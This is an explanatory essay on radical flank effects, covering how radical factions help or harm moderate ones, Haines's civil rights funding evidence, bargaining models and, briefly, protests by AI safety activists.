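# Radical flank effects and whether movement splits help or hurt reform

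## Radical flanks, moderates and what counts as helping

A radical flank effect occurs when a social movement's more radical groups help or harm its more moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines named it in the 1980s, when he asked whether Black militants in the United States had helped moderate civil rights groups such as the NAACP or reduced their white support. People who campaign for limits on artificial intelligence now ask the same question about their own movement, because some of them write policy papers while others hold hunger strikes outside AI company offices.

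On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic, as Pho reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). About two weeks earlier, AI researchers and local people had protested there on the day of the company's stock market debut, according to Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026). Advocates disagree about how such protests affect the rest of the movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who fears that a popular campaign ties reasonable safety organisations to protesters whom outsiders see as crackpots. The essay *Explaining the Joke*, which favours a pause in AI development and draws on the activist Holly Elmore, argues instead that fringe groups give moderates more room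 by widening what people will consider. Both could be right if they are considering different gains and losses, which is also the source of much of the disagreement among researchers.

### Movements, organisations and factions

In *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues define a social movement as an organised effort by many people to change some major aspect of society, or to resist such a change. The word "organised" needs some care because, as the political scientist and feminist Jo Freeman (1978) pointed out, most movements are not organisations and so cannot make conscious decisions about their direction. They usually consist of many core groups surrounded by a wide ring of sympathisers.

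A movement organisation, by contrast, is a formal group that pursues the movement's goals, such as the NAACP or Friends of the Earth. It has officers, a budget and the ability to make decisions. A faction is a part of a movement with its own demands, tactics or beliefs, and may be one organisation, several allied ones, or a wing within one. The difference between a movement and an organisation matters to anyone seeking advice from this research, because an organisation can make decisions that nobody can make for a whole movement. The NAACP's leaders could decide what to say about the Black Panther Party, but nobody could decide whether the civil rights movement should have a Black Panther Party.

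Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, distinguishes infighting, in which activists disagree about strategy and about who belongs, from factionalism, in which the rivals are organised and the dispute is more serious, and from schism, in which some members formally break away. A radical group can help or hurt a moderate one without any of these, even if the two have never shared a member or communicated, as long as outsiders are aware of both. Whether radicals help moderates is therefore a separate question from whether quarrels and splits keep a movement from achieving its goals, though the same episode often raises both.

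### Where the term came from

Freeman wrote of a "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock say she meant the parts of the women's movement whose goals departed from those of most of its organisations, including lesbian and socialist feminists. She argued that these women pushed mainstream groups to do more than moderates were willing to do, and that their presence strengthened the bargaining position of reformist bodies such as the National Organization for Women. Her use of the term does not involve violence or even street protest.

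Haines turned the phrase into a testable claim. Many observers believed that Black militants had provoked a "white backlash" that hurt the whole movement. Haines tested this belief in a 1984 article on the funding of civil rights groups and then in a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. The book concluded that the radicals had helped on balance, partly because moderate groups' outside income rose as the radicals appeared. In his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines credits earlier writers on the civil rights, feminist, labour and anti-nuclear movements with noticing something similar before the effect had a name. Historians of American labour, for instance, had argued that collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist unions had mobilised.

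The entry describes radical flank effects as interactive processes involving radical factions, moderate factions and third parties outside the movement, in which the radicals' actions harm or benefit (or both) the moderates' reputation and effectiveness. Haines measures radicalism by the legitimacy that the relevant outside audiences grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A radical flank is therefore a faction that these audiences see as more extreme than the rest of its movement, and a moderate faction is one they see as more legitimate.

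"Radical" and "moderate" are relative labels, and a group's label can change. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) gives the NAACP as an example. People first saw its legal and political work as radical, but the same work looked moderate once groups such as the Black Panther Party had taken up protests and armed community patrols.

This is a sensible way to define the terms, but it can make a study partly circular. The supposed benefit of radicals is that they make other groups look more legitimate. If "moderate" means "more legitimate in the eyes of the public", then sorting groups by their reputation after the radicals arrive partly assumes that result. It is safer to fix the labels beforehand, or to sort groups by something that does not depend on the outcome, such as whether they break the law.

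A radical flank effect is positive when radicals cause moderates to gain support, money, access to decision-makers or concessions, and negative when radicals cause moderates to lose them. A moderate group may prosper alongside a radical one simply because their shared goal has become popular, so the right comparison is with what the moderates would have had if the radicals had not acted.

Some authors also include a mechanism in the definition. Grandy and Hiatt define a positive effect as one in which radical tactics make moderate ones look more reasonable. This definition is too narrow for general use, since officials may grant moderates a concession just to end a crisis, without thinking any better of them.

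### Tactics, demands and beliefs

A group can be radical in its tactics, in its demands, or in its beliefs and attitude to compromise. Chenoweth and Schock draw these distinctions from earlier research and assess each one separately. Scholars usually rank nonviolent direct action as a more radical tactic than conventional politics, and violence as more radical still. Demanding revolution is more radical than demanding reform, which is more radical than supporting the status quo. Chenoweth and Schock count violent language, an exclusionary ideology and a refusal to bargain as signs of radical beliefs and rhetoric.

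Later researchers adopted this three-part definition but mostly studied one part of it. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) repeat it in full in *The Radical Flank*, but in both of their experiments the flank differs from the moderates only in its methods. Shuman and colleagues include it in their glossary, but when they classify types of protest, they treat a movement with a radical flank as one in which a small violent group exists alongside a larger nonviolent one. Chenoweth and Schock openly narrow the definition. They prefer the term "violent flank" and examine armed groups active at the same time as 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns. All of those campaigns sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede, so they were already radical in the scale of their demands.

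This narrower focus makes the research cleaner but limits what its findings can support. Evidence that rioters drive voters away from their allies is weak evidence about a group that makes sweeping demands politely.

### What a flank can change

Radicals can affect several things at once, and studies differ in which one they measure. Dasch and colleagues name this as one reason why the literature conflicts. The main outcomes are these:

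- Support for the radicals themselves. Dasch and colleagues measure support for a group by asking people whether they would join its protests, give it money or share its posts.
- Support for the moderates. The same questions serve, but a researcher has to ask them separately about each group. In one of the experiments by Dasch and colleagues the contrast mainly raised support for the moderates, and in the other it mainly lowered support for the radicals.
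- Support for the cause, meaning agreement with the change that both groups want. A person can back a carbon tax and dislike everyone who marches for it.
- Money, which was Haines's main measure.
- Policy: laws, permits, company commitments. The bar varies a great deal. Grandy and Hiatt look at whether hydroelectric projects in the United States obtained licences, while Chenoweth and Schock count a campaign as successful only if it met all its stated objectives within a year of its peak.
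- Repression, such as arrests, bans and violence by the authorities, which may fall on moderates as well as radicals.

Shuman and colleagues add that a protest's measured effect depends as much on the audience as on the outcome studied. In their review, peaceful and lawful protest was best at drawing sympathisers into a movement. More disruptive protest, sometimes including protest with a radical flank, seemed better at getting people who resist a change to accept a new policy. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same march if one polled only sympathisers about joining in and the other polled only opponents about a bill.

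The same radical act can help moderates by one measure and harm them by another, as an invented case shows. A dye works discharges into a river. A river trust petitions the council for a stricter permit, and a smaller group pours concrete into the outfall pipe. Over the following year, the trust's donations rise from £40,000 to £70,000, and the council imposes the stricter permit to end the trouble. The share of townspeople who want tougher pollution rules in general falls from 60 to 52 per cent, and the police ban all gatherings near the works, including the trust's annual river walk. In this case, the concrete caused all four changes. An analyst who looks at the donations or the permit will report a positive radical flank effect, but one who looks at the ban will report a negative one. The fall in public support is strictly neither, because it is a loss to the cause and may not affect the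 trust for years.

Real campaigns show the same pattern. Tompkins, in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015), found that radical flanks increased repression and were associated with lower mobilisation afterwards. Yet Dasch and colleagues list Tompkins among the studies with favourable results because they are considering the study's measure of campaign progress. Chenoweth and Schock similarly criticise the field for often treating funding and attention as a campaign's ends rather than its means. They also warn that averages can hide opposing effects. If a flank shields activists from state violence but also frightens off recruits, a study of final outcomes may find no effect.

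The radicals have fortunes of their own, and a scorecard for moderates alone leaves them out. In a 2002 conference paper on nationalist movements the political scientist Devashree Gupta set the two side by side:

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| Radicals gain | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement becomes more radical and drives moderates away (negative radical flank effect) |
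| Radicals lose | The movement becomes more moderate and wins mild concessions (positive radical flank effect) | The whole movement grows weaker |

Gupta reserves the term "radical flank effect" for the two cells in which one side gains at the other's expense. Haines defines it more broadly, and his sense is more common. If radicals cause a gain for moderates and also do well themselves, he would still count it as a benefit to the moderates. Each outcome also needs its own table. If the activists who poured concrete in the invented river town end up in court and lose their supporters, the case belongs at the bottom left for money and policy, but at the bottom right for repression, because the ban hit everyone.

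### The activist's dilemma, agenda-setting and the range of acceptable opinion

People often confuse the flank effect with three related ideas. One is the activist's dilemma, a term Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff introduced in 2020 for the way disruptive tactics win attention but lower support for those who use them. According to their paper's abstract, support falls because people identify less with the movement. The paper does not contradict the essay's claim about radical flanks, though a commenter on *Explaining the Joke* quotes the abstract at length to challenge the case for protest. The dilemma concerns how disruptive activists affect their own standing, whereas a flank effect concerns how they affect another group's. A road blockade might make the blockaders hated and a politer group better liked, or it might make both less popular, and the dilemma alone gives no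 way to tell which.

Agenda-setting means changing what people talk about. Grandy and Hiatt cite research on Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest camps against inequality, which found that the anarchists' radical positions helped more moderate socialists put income inequality on the political agenda. Transformer gives a similar account of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in the United Kingdom. The public disliked its tactics, and the group declared that direct action had not achieved its goals, but the research organisation Social Change Lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. More attention counts as a flank effect only when a moderate group gains something from it, such as a meeting with a minister that it would not otherwise have had.

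The phrase "Overton window" refers to the range of policies that a politician can back without seeming extreme. A shift in that range is different from a flank effect, which concerns groups rather than positions. Radicals who call for a total ban may make a strict licence sound ordinary, which may help a moderate group that has long asked for the licence. But a governing party could also adopt the licence and ignore the moderates, who would see their policy enacted without gaining members, money or access. Donors who are frightened of radicals may also give to moderates even if the window does not move. Evidence of a shifted window therefore shows one way moderates might gain, but researchers still have to check whether they did.

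### Two cases that strain the definition

Some groups make sweeping demands but pursue them politely. Kretschmer describes pacifists who rejected force under any provocation and whose beliefs left no room for compromise with the more pragmatic wing of the peace movement. A group of such pacifists that only held vigils and wrote to legislators would be radical in demands and beliefs but moderate in tactics on Chenoweth and Schock's scales. There is no rule for combining the three ratings into one score.

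Under Haines's definition, whether a group is a radical flank depends on the audience. The society may be a radical flank to a defence minister who reads its letters and grants it no legitimacy, but not to a passer-by who sees only candles. Any claim about such a group therefore has to name both the audience and the kind of radicalism. Among AI groups, PauseAI is similarly hard to classify. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that it calls for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general systems and has mostly held small protests. PauseAI also forbids its members to break the law.

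It is harder still when two groups want different things. Haines could rank his organisations from moderate to radical. Mary Nell Morgan, who reviewed his 1988 book in Southern Changes, gives his order for seven of them, from the National Urban League at the moderate end, through the NAACP and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee at the radical end. A single ranking like this works only if the groups want change in roughly the same direction but to different degrees.

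In Kretschmer's account, the American anti-nuclear movement had disputes of both kinds. In the early 1980s moderates wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons, and older peace groups replied that a freeze would leave the deeper causes of war untouched. Those positions fit on one line, since a freeze is a small step towards disarmament. The Mobilization for Survival, a coalition that activists formed in 1977, combined groups with different concerns. Its founding peace groups cared about weapons and war, while many of the local groups that joined cared about nuclear power stations and other facilities near their homes. These concerns don't fit on one line, because a government could scrap its bombs and keep its reactors, or do the reverse. A general would probably have seen the peace groups as the extremists, while an electricity company would probably have seen the local groups that way.

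In a case like that, a group is a radical flank only for an audience that sees both groups as part of the same cause and finds that group more extreme. If the audience sees two separate causes, there is no flank, and the groups affect each other in more ordinary ways, as rivals for members, money and press coverage. Kretschmer reports this kind of rivalry: the local groups drew far more media attention and pulled the coalition towards opposing everything nuclear, while the older groups complained that the newcomers had no coherent plan. A rough test is whether a concession to one group would partly meet the other's demands. A freeze would do so for a campaigner who wants total disarmament, but closing a power station would not for someone worried only about missiles.

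## How radicals could raise or lower the fortunes of moderates

Once an audience sees two groups as part of the same cause, the more radical group can affect the more moderate one in at least four ways. Contrast and assimilation work through opinion, when the radicals' actions make people like the moderates more or less. Crisis bargaining and the spread of repression work through decisions by an authority, such as a government or an employer, and can happen even if nobody's opinion of the moderates changes. Chenoweth and Schock list a few more, such as armed groups protecting peaceful activists from state violence, but most of the debate concerns these four. Each depends on a sequence of steps, some of which are much less certain than others.

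### Contrast

People who already know of a radical group judge a moderate group against it, so the moderate group looks milder than it otherwise would. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so a group that looks reasonable seems more like them. They identify with it more and become more willing to support it.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, set out this sequence and found results that fit it in two online experiments. They also suggest that people who assume the public dislikes the radicals may infer that it approves of the moderates, and may support the moderates partly for that reason.

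The comparison is the step most likely to fail, because a person has to know about both groups and have both in mind at once. Participants in the experiments read about one group shortly after the other. Simpson and colleagues warn that this probably favours contrast, and that with a longer gap people might carry their bad impression of the radicals over to the moderates. Outside an experiment, many people will see a road blockade on the news but never hear of the group sending evidence to a parliamentary committee, so they have no moderate group to compare with the radicals.

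The last step is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers measured how strongly people identified with the moderate group but did not vary it independently. Some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it. An earlier study that followed people over time found influence in both directions, though the influence of identification on support was stronger.

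### Assimilation

The same radical act can have the opposite effect through assimilation. A person who takes the act as typical of the whole movement judges the moderate group to be more extreme than before, then identifies with it less and withdraws support. This is commonly called guilt by association.

The doubtful step here is that people will judge the whole movement by what one group does. In the invented river town, someone who has given money to the trust for ten years is unlikely to blame it for the concrete in the outfall pipe, but a resident who has never heard of the trust knows only that "the river people" did it. Assimilation should therefore be strongest among people who know least about the movement, and these are often the people a moderate group most needs to win over.

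Simpson and colleagues point out that leaders of a counter-movement may deliberately link moderates to radicals, which could cancel or reverse a contrast effect. Governments have done the same. According to Chenoweth and Schock, states may label nonviolent movements as violent or terrorist, and may send in agents provocateurs to start violence that justifies the label. Neither experiment by Simpson and colleagues included an opponent of this kind, and the moderate groups in them did not disown the radicals. Their results are good evidence that a contrast effect can occur when nobody is disputing whether the moderates and radicals belong together, but much weaker evidence about what happens when an opponent, such as a hostile newspaper, repeatedly links the two groups.

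### Crisis bargaining

Haines uses employers' acceptance of labour unions as an example of crisis bargaining. Workers strike, and some of them demand control over how their factories are run. The strikes, and the prospect of more, make it expensive for an employer to keep refusing every demand. Recognising a union that wants to negotiate over pay and hours looks like a small loss compared with giving up control of production. The employer signs an agreement with the union, and the radicals lose their following because enough workers are satisfied.

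The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a deal with moderates will bring peace. Union leaders who sign an agreement do not control the socialists on the shop floor, so strikes may continue even after the employer makes concessions. An employer who expects this will not sign the agreement.

*Better the Devil You Know?* (Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch 2019) offers one account of how a deal with moderates could calm a conflict when they do not control the radicals. A violent fringe grows by recruiting from the moderates' supporters. If the moderates have a central leadership and a clear chain of command, they can persuade those supporters to stay, and the fringe runs out of recruits. A government should therefore be more willing to concede when it faces both a threat of escalation and a moderate movement organised well enough to contain it.

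The researchers tested this on yearly records of nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, nearly all of which sought large changes such as a new regime or secession. They counted a year as one with fringe terrorism if groups with the same goals as the campaign carried out at least three attacks. Campaigns made substantial gains in 46 per cent of the years with terrorism and 36 per cent of the years without it. After the researchers controlled for campaign size, repression and other factors, terrorism was associated with a clearly higher chance of gains only where the campaign had a centralised, hierarchical leadership. They found no such pattern for riots, and attributed this to riots being too disorganised to signal a coming war.

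Armed groups may benefit only well-led campaigns, which may help explain why Chenoweth and Schock found no overall benefit. The link is still only a correlation. The researchers observed how a campaign was organised, but not whether officials believed that a deal would bring calm.

Case studies give a closer view of the reasoning of the people involved. In Albania in November 1990, crowds lynched police officers and attacked public buildings, and the Communist leader Ramiz Alia warned of anarchy. The next month moderates founded the Democratic Party, whose spokesman condemned the violence. Alia met its leaders, dismissed five members of the politburo and promised multi-party elections. The sequence fits the theory that radicals can help moderates win concessions, but communist governments had been falling all over Eastern Europe, and Alia might well have conceded anyway. In Sri Lanka the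 moderate Tamil leaders failed to build a coherent mass movement, and the Liberation Tigers, at first a violent fringe, displaced them. The resulting civil war lasted decades, and the government won.

In the master's thesis *Shared Terrains*, Macías Medellín (2020) objects that a movement organised enough to keep the peace could also take the concession and then start a war. In this account, rulers consider both what they would lose by holding out and what assurances they have that they will be safe, that they may hold power again, and that nobody will wreck the deal. Macías Medellín argues that moderates give the best assurances when they avoid coordinating with the radicals and can plausibly deny any link. The evidence for this is mixed. In data from 1955 to 2013, campaigns in which moderates and radicals acted side by side without coordinating did better than violent campaigns, but no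 better than those in which the two coordinated. An advantage appeared only in narrower circumstances, for instance when violent and nonviolent action increased together.

The same logic applies to companies. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models two firms competing for a partnership with a cooperative activist group. A confrontational group then attacks whichever firm the cooperative group turns down. In the simplest version, both firms face the same threat and the cooperative group favours neither. Each firm then offers concessions worth *r* + *h*, where *r* is the value of the cooperative group's endorsement and *h* is the harm the hostile campaign would do. The offer therefore rises one for one with the threatened harm.

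Baron and colleagues then had people play the firms and activists online, in an invented dispute over internet privacy. Firms offered the cooperative group more when the threatened harm was greater, while the players' attitudes to one another had little effect. Donors in the model also have a reason to move money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one, because a bigger threat improves the deal. A moderate group could therefore win larger concessions while its income fell. However, the rules of the game guaranteed that a firm chosen by the cooperative group was safe from attack, which is the step most likely to fail in practice.

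### Repression that spreads

Radicals can also provoke repression that harms moderates. When radicals break the law or use violence, officials may respond with force, arrests or new restrictions against the whole movement, either because they cannot tell the groups apart or because they benefit from treating them alike. Moderates can then lose leaders, members or the right to assemble.

Repression of radicals may not spread to moderates. Police could arrest the people who poured the concrete and leave the river trust alone. Belgioioso and colleagues note that it is difficult and slow to target only a violent fringe, so governments are tempted to repress more broadly. But broad repression often backfires, because force against peaceful people can win them sympathy and turn the security forces against the government.

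Violence by radicals weakens that protection. Backfire depends on the public seeing the victims as peaceful, as Chenoweth and Schock explain, and a government can justify a crackdown more convincingly when an armed group is active. A violent flank may therefore make repression more likely and less politically damaging to the government. This fits the rise in repression that Tompkins found.

### Gupta's game

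Gupta also modeled the choices facing moderates and authorities as a game in which the two sides take turns. The moderates move first, choosing whether to separate themselves clearly from the radicals. The authority they are lobbying then concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the outcome depends on whether it is strong enough to suppress the movement.

| Moderates | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
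| Separate | Concedes | Moderates gain and radicals lose (positive radical flank effect) |
| Separate | Refuses, and is strong | Repression weakens the whole movement |
| Separate | Refuses, and is weak | Radicals gain and moderates lose (negative radical flank effect) |
| Do not separate | Concedes | The whole movement gains |
| Do not separate | Refuses, and is strong | Repression weakens the whole movement |
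| Do not separate | Refuses, and is weak | The whole movement gains |

The two halves of the table show that if the authority's response is already fixed, moderates who care only about their own gains never have a reason to separate from the radicals. If the authority is going to concede, the moderates gain whether or not they separate. If it is strong and going to refuse, they lose either way. If it is weak and going to refuse, the radicals win, so the moderates gain if they have stayed with them and lose if they have separated.

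Moderates therefore have reason to separate from radicals only if doing so changes how the authority responds. An authority that faces a united movement can only give in to all of it or to none of it. If the moderates stand apart, it can grant them something mild and give the radicals nothing, which is a smaller concession than giving in to the whole movement. A weak authority should find this attractive, because if it refused, the radicals it fears most would win. A strong authority has less reason to make the offer, because it can suppress both groups. Whether moderates gain by separating thus depends on how strong the authority is, which they may not know when they have to choose.

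In this simplified game, an authority is either strong or weak, and a concession to the moderates always settles the dispute. Including the downsides of the choices makes it possible to relax both assumptions.

### An illustration with numbers

In the river town example, now with new invented figures, the council counts granting the stricter permit as a loss of 30 and full disruption of the town as a loss of 100, in whatever units it uses to weigh lost jobs against trouble. It picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

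Without radicals, the chance of full disruption is 20 per cent, so refusing the permit carries an expected loss of 20, and the council refuses. When a radical group appears, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the expected loss to 50, so the council grants the permit. Each of the other rows in the table changes one further thing.

| Situation | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Cost of repressing | Council's choice |
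|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radicals, 20% chance of disruption | 20 | 30 | Not an option | Refuse |
| Radicals, 50% chance | 50 | 30 | Not an option | Concede |
| Radicals, and repression would end the disruption | 50 | 30 | 25 | Repress |
| Radicals, and half the expected disruption would continue after a deal | 50 | 55 | Not an option | Refuse |

The 55 in the last row is the 30 for the permit plus half of the expected disruption of 50. In general, the council concedes when *C* + *spD* is lower than both *pD* and *R*, where *C* is the cost of the concession, *p* is the chance of disruption, *D* is the full cost of disruption, *s* is the share of expected disruption that would continue after a deal, and *R* is the cost of repression.

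If a deal would bring complete calm and the council cannot use repression, the radicals change its decision only when the permit costs between 20 and 50. Below 20 the council would have granted the permit without them, and above 50 it refuses even with them. A moderate group that wins a low-cost concession while radicals are active may therefore have won it without their help.

With the permit at 30, the council is better off refusing unless the deal also removes more than 60 per cent of the expected disruption. That would be hard for the trust to achieve, because it has no control over the radicals using the concrete.

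If repression costs the council 25 and the ban covers the trust's own events, the radicals leave the trust worse off. Before they appeared, the council would have ignored the trust, because doing nothing cost only 20. Now it bans everyone's gatherings. But if the ban left a fifth of the expected disruption in place, its total cost would rise to 35, and the council would go back to granting the permit.

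If repression is not an option, conceding is the better choice under the formula once the expected disruption passes 60, even if half of it would survive a deal. But if radicals threatened more disruption, the other numbers would probably change too. A larger radical group is harder to calm with a mild concession, and the public may object less when the police move against it. The conference paper *Strength in Weakness* similarly argues that weak flanks make the centre of a movement look moderate and allow an effective good cop/bad cop routine, while strong ones damage the movement's credibility and invite a backlash.

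### Conditions that favour a positive effect

The mechanisms and the example suggest five conditions under which radicals are more likely to help moderates than harm them. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much more than others.

- Audiences can tell the groups apart. Contrast depends on this, and so does a settlement with one group alone. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues built the condition in by describing two separately named groups, so they did not test what happens when the difference is blurred. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, found that conflict within the Texas women's movement helped activists by fuelling a radical flank effect, but this is a single case, and Macías Medellín found no general advantage for moderates who avoided coordination.
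- A moderate partner exists that can make a deal and keep its supporters. This has the most direct test, in the work of Belgioioso and colleagues on centrally led campaigns. That test concerns terrorism alongside movements that mostly wanted to replace a government or leave a state, so it may not carry over to a group that wants a new regulation.
- A deal calms the conflict. The argument for this is strong, since an authority gains little by paying for peace it will not get. The evidence is indirect, because leadership structure only stands in for the ability to bring calm, and Baron and colleagues wrote the calm into the rules of their game.
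- Polarisation is low. In a polarised country opponents have more to gain from tying moderates to radicals, and a larger audience ready to believe them. This is mostly argument. Simpson and colleagues found that participants' party identification made no difference to their results, but none of those participants had heard a politician or a partisan news channel link the two groups.
- Repression is costly for the authority. This follows from Gupta's game and from the numbers above, and research on backfire makes it plausible. Belgioioso and colleagues found that campaigns facing harsher repression were less likely to make gains, which is consistent with it, but they measured how much repression governments used and not what it cost them.

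Some of these conditions conflict. Moderates who keep enough distance from the radicals to look different may have little influence over them, or over the supporters the radicals are trying to recruit, and so may be unable to offer the calm that an authority wants. Moderates close enough to offer that calm are easier to blame for what the radicals do.

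## Civil rights: funding, legislation and violence

Haines developed the idea of a radical flank effect by studying the American civil rights movement, and arguments about it still return to that case. Between 1957 and 1970 the movement included lawyers, ministers, students and eventually armed militants, and it won some of the largest reforms in the country's history. The moderate groups plainly did well for much of that time, but it is less clear how much they owed to the radicals, or whether riots and sit-ins should be analyzed together.

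### Seven organisations in order

The table lists the seven organisations Haines followed, from most moderate to most radical, in the order given in Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990).

| Organisation | Main work |
|---|---|
| National Urban League | Jobs and social services for Black people in cities |
| NAACP | Lawsuits, lobbying and local branches |
| NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund | Lawsuits, independently of the NAACP |
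| Southern Regional Council | Research and reports on discrimination |
| Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) | Marches and boycotts, led by Martin Luther King and other ministers |
| Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) | Nonviolent direct action |
| Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) | Sit-ins, then organising voters in the rural South |

This order fits the late 1960s better than the late 1950s. Alabama forced the NAACP to stop working in the state in 1956, and King and other ministers formed the SCLC only in 1957. Students did not found SNCC until 1960, after the sit-ins at segregated lunch counters had begun. In 1961 CORE began the Freedom Rides, in which Black and white passengers travelled together through the South on interstate buses, and white mobs attacked them. Lawsuits came to look conventional compared with these protests.

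SNCC and CORE became more radical in 1966, when both adopted the slogan Black Power, which stood for Black-led institutions, self-defence and less dependence on white allies. The Black Panther Party formed later that year. Many white Americans had seen King as an agitator in 1963, but some of them now saw him as the acceptable alternative. The radicals of 1961 were Freedom Riders, but by 1968 they included people who carried rifles, so a finding that radicals helped over the whole period could be true of the Freedom Riders but not of the armed activists.

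### Haines's evidence on money

In his book, Haines measured each group's outside ("exogenous") income from 1952 to 1970. This money came from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, companies, government, and bodies such as social and fraternal clubs. He treated a rise in the moderates' outside income as a sign that radicals had helped them, and a fall as a sign of harm.

The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, according to Morgan, and the whole movement's total climbed steeply in the 1960s. After 1965, the outside income of SNCC and CORE generally fell. A white backlash against the entire movement should have reduced every group's income, but that did not happen. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding. According to Chenoweth and Schock's research summary, he and others linked the increase to the urban riots and the rise of Black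 Power. Either contrast or crisis bargaining could explain it, since a company might give to the Urban League because the group now seemed reasonable or because the company wanted to prevent unrest.

The rise in the early 1960s is weak evidence for this conclusion because the whole movement was gaining at once. Growing sympathy for the cause would produce the same pattern, and pictures of police dogs attacking marchers in Birmingham gave people reason for sympathy. The divergence after 1965 is harder to explain by sympathy alone, which should have kept money flowing to SNCC and CORE as well.

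The divergence in funding between moderate and radical groups has more than one explanation. Donors frightened by the radicals may have given new money to moderates, or existing donors may have moved their gifts from SNCC to the Urban League. Either way, the radicals would have increased the moderates' funding, but if donors only moved their gifts, the movement's total funding did not grow. SNCC's loss of outside income was also partly its own choice rather than a result of donors' opinions, because Black Power leaders such as Stokely Carmichael rejected a strategy that relied on white conscience and white funding.

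Estimates and missing figures account for 46 per cent of the outside income, as Morgan points out and Haines acknowledged. If 46 per cent of a year's total consisted of estimates, and all of them were 30 per cent too high, the recorded total would be about 12 per cent too high. An error of that size could not turn a doubling into a fall, but it could reverse the order of two years that differed by a tenth. Missing figures are a worse problem because the size of the error is unknown. The data therefore support a broad rise in income better than they support a jump in the year of a particular riot.

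Morgan also found it unclear why Haines chose these seven groups. The Black Muslims and the Black Panthers are central to Haines's argument that frightening alternatives made moderates acceptable, yet neither appears in the income figures. SNCC was the most radical group whose accounts he followed.

Outside income is also a poor measure of a group's strength. Fincke explains in *Inspiration from Fundraising History* that churches and mass meetings raised so much money that many Black communities could run successful campaigns with little or no outside help. The 1953 bus boycott in Baton Rouge provided the model for this. Counting only outside income would make a self-funded group look weaker than one with a large foundation grant but few members.

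### Other reasons for donors to give

Donors had reasons to give that had little to do with militants. Early in the period, the NAACP's lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation. People like to back winners, so some later donations may have been a response to the moderates' own success. Haines's method cannot distinguish this from a flank effect, because it treats every rise in funding as help from the radicals.

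Changes inside the foundations also mattered. Between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 per cent to 40 per cent of the Ford Foundation's domestic programme spending, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. This rise coincided with the riots and Black Power, which fits Haines's argument. But new leaders took over at Ford in the same years, and its programme staff were pressing for more open support of racial justice groups. The new leaders may have been responding to the riots. Annual totals don't show what worried the people who approved the grants, so choosing between these explanations would require their letters and minutes.

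Historians have this kind of evidence for one large grant programme, the Voter Education Project. Chin's *Dealing with Funders* retells its history from Evan Faulkenbury's book *Poll Power*. The Freedom Rides embarrassed President Kennedy's administration abroad and threatened its support among southern Democrats. Attorney General Robert Kennedy wanted activists to work on voter registration, which he expected to provoke less anger than integration. Officials met Stephen Currier, the head of the Taconic Foundation, and lobbied civil rights leaders to accept the plan. Taconic and other foundations then paid for the project. The Southern Regional Council ran it, and the money was shared among the main civil rights groups.

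In this case disruption did bring in money, and the donors' motives are on record. But CORE and SNCC were among the groups the project was meant to fund, so the radicals' disruption raised money for radicals as well as moderates. The foundations paid the Southern Regional Council, one of the moderate groups on Haines's list, and the council passed grants on to others. Income totals can therefore count the same dollar twice, once for the council and again for SNCC, unless researchers remove these transfers.

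### What the money was for

The Kennedys and the foundations expected something in return for this money, and SNCC nearly split over whether to take it. Some members saw the grants as an attempt to pay them to give up direct action. Others replied that sit-ins could not produce lasting change without votes. More funding may therefore leave a group less free to pursue the reforms it wants.

In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues that the NAACP underwent "movement capture" in the 1920s and 1930s. In this process, private funders use their money to shape the agenda of an organisation that needs it. The funder in her case was the American Fund for Public Service, usually known as the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation that began work in 1922.

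At that time the NAACP's main concern was lynching and mob violence. Its anti-lynching bill had passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate. In 1923 the NAACP won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair. The Garland Fund gave small grants for the anti-lynching campaign and at first let grantees set their own priorities. In 1929 its board stopped accepting applications and decided to design projects itself.

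A committee of the fund then proposed spending about $300,000 on Black civil rights, with only $10,000 for work on lynching. By 1930 the plan had shrunk to $100,000 for lawsuits on schools, segregated railway carriages, juries and housing, and no longer included lynching. The fund's board approved it six to five. After the Depression cut the value of the fund's investments, Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new full-time lawyer, concentrated the remaining money on education. That work eventually led to *Brown*.

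Francis counted mentions of violence, education, voting and labour in the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Violence came up most often in every year up to 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply. She also compared the archives of the NAACP and the fund. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, the fund's only Black director and a leader of the NAACP, put anti-lynching work first in a list of five recommendations and school funding last. In 1930 Walter White of the NAACP sent the fund a draft of the new plan, saying he had "no pride of authorship" in it.

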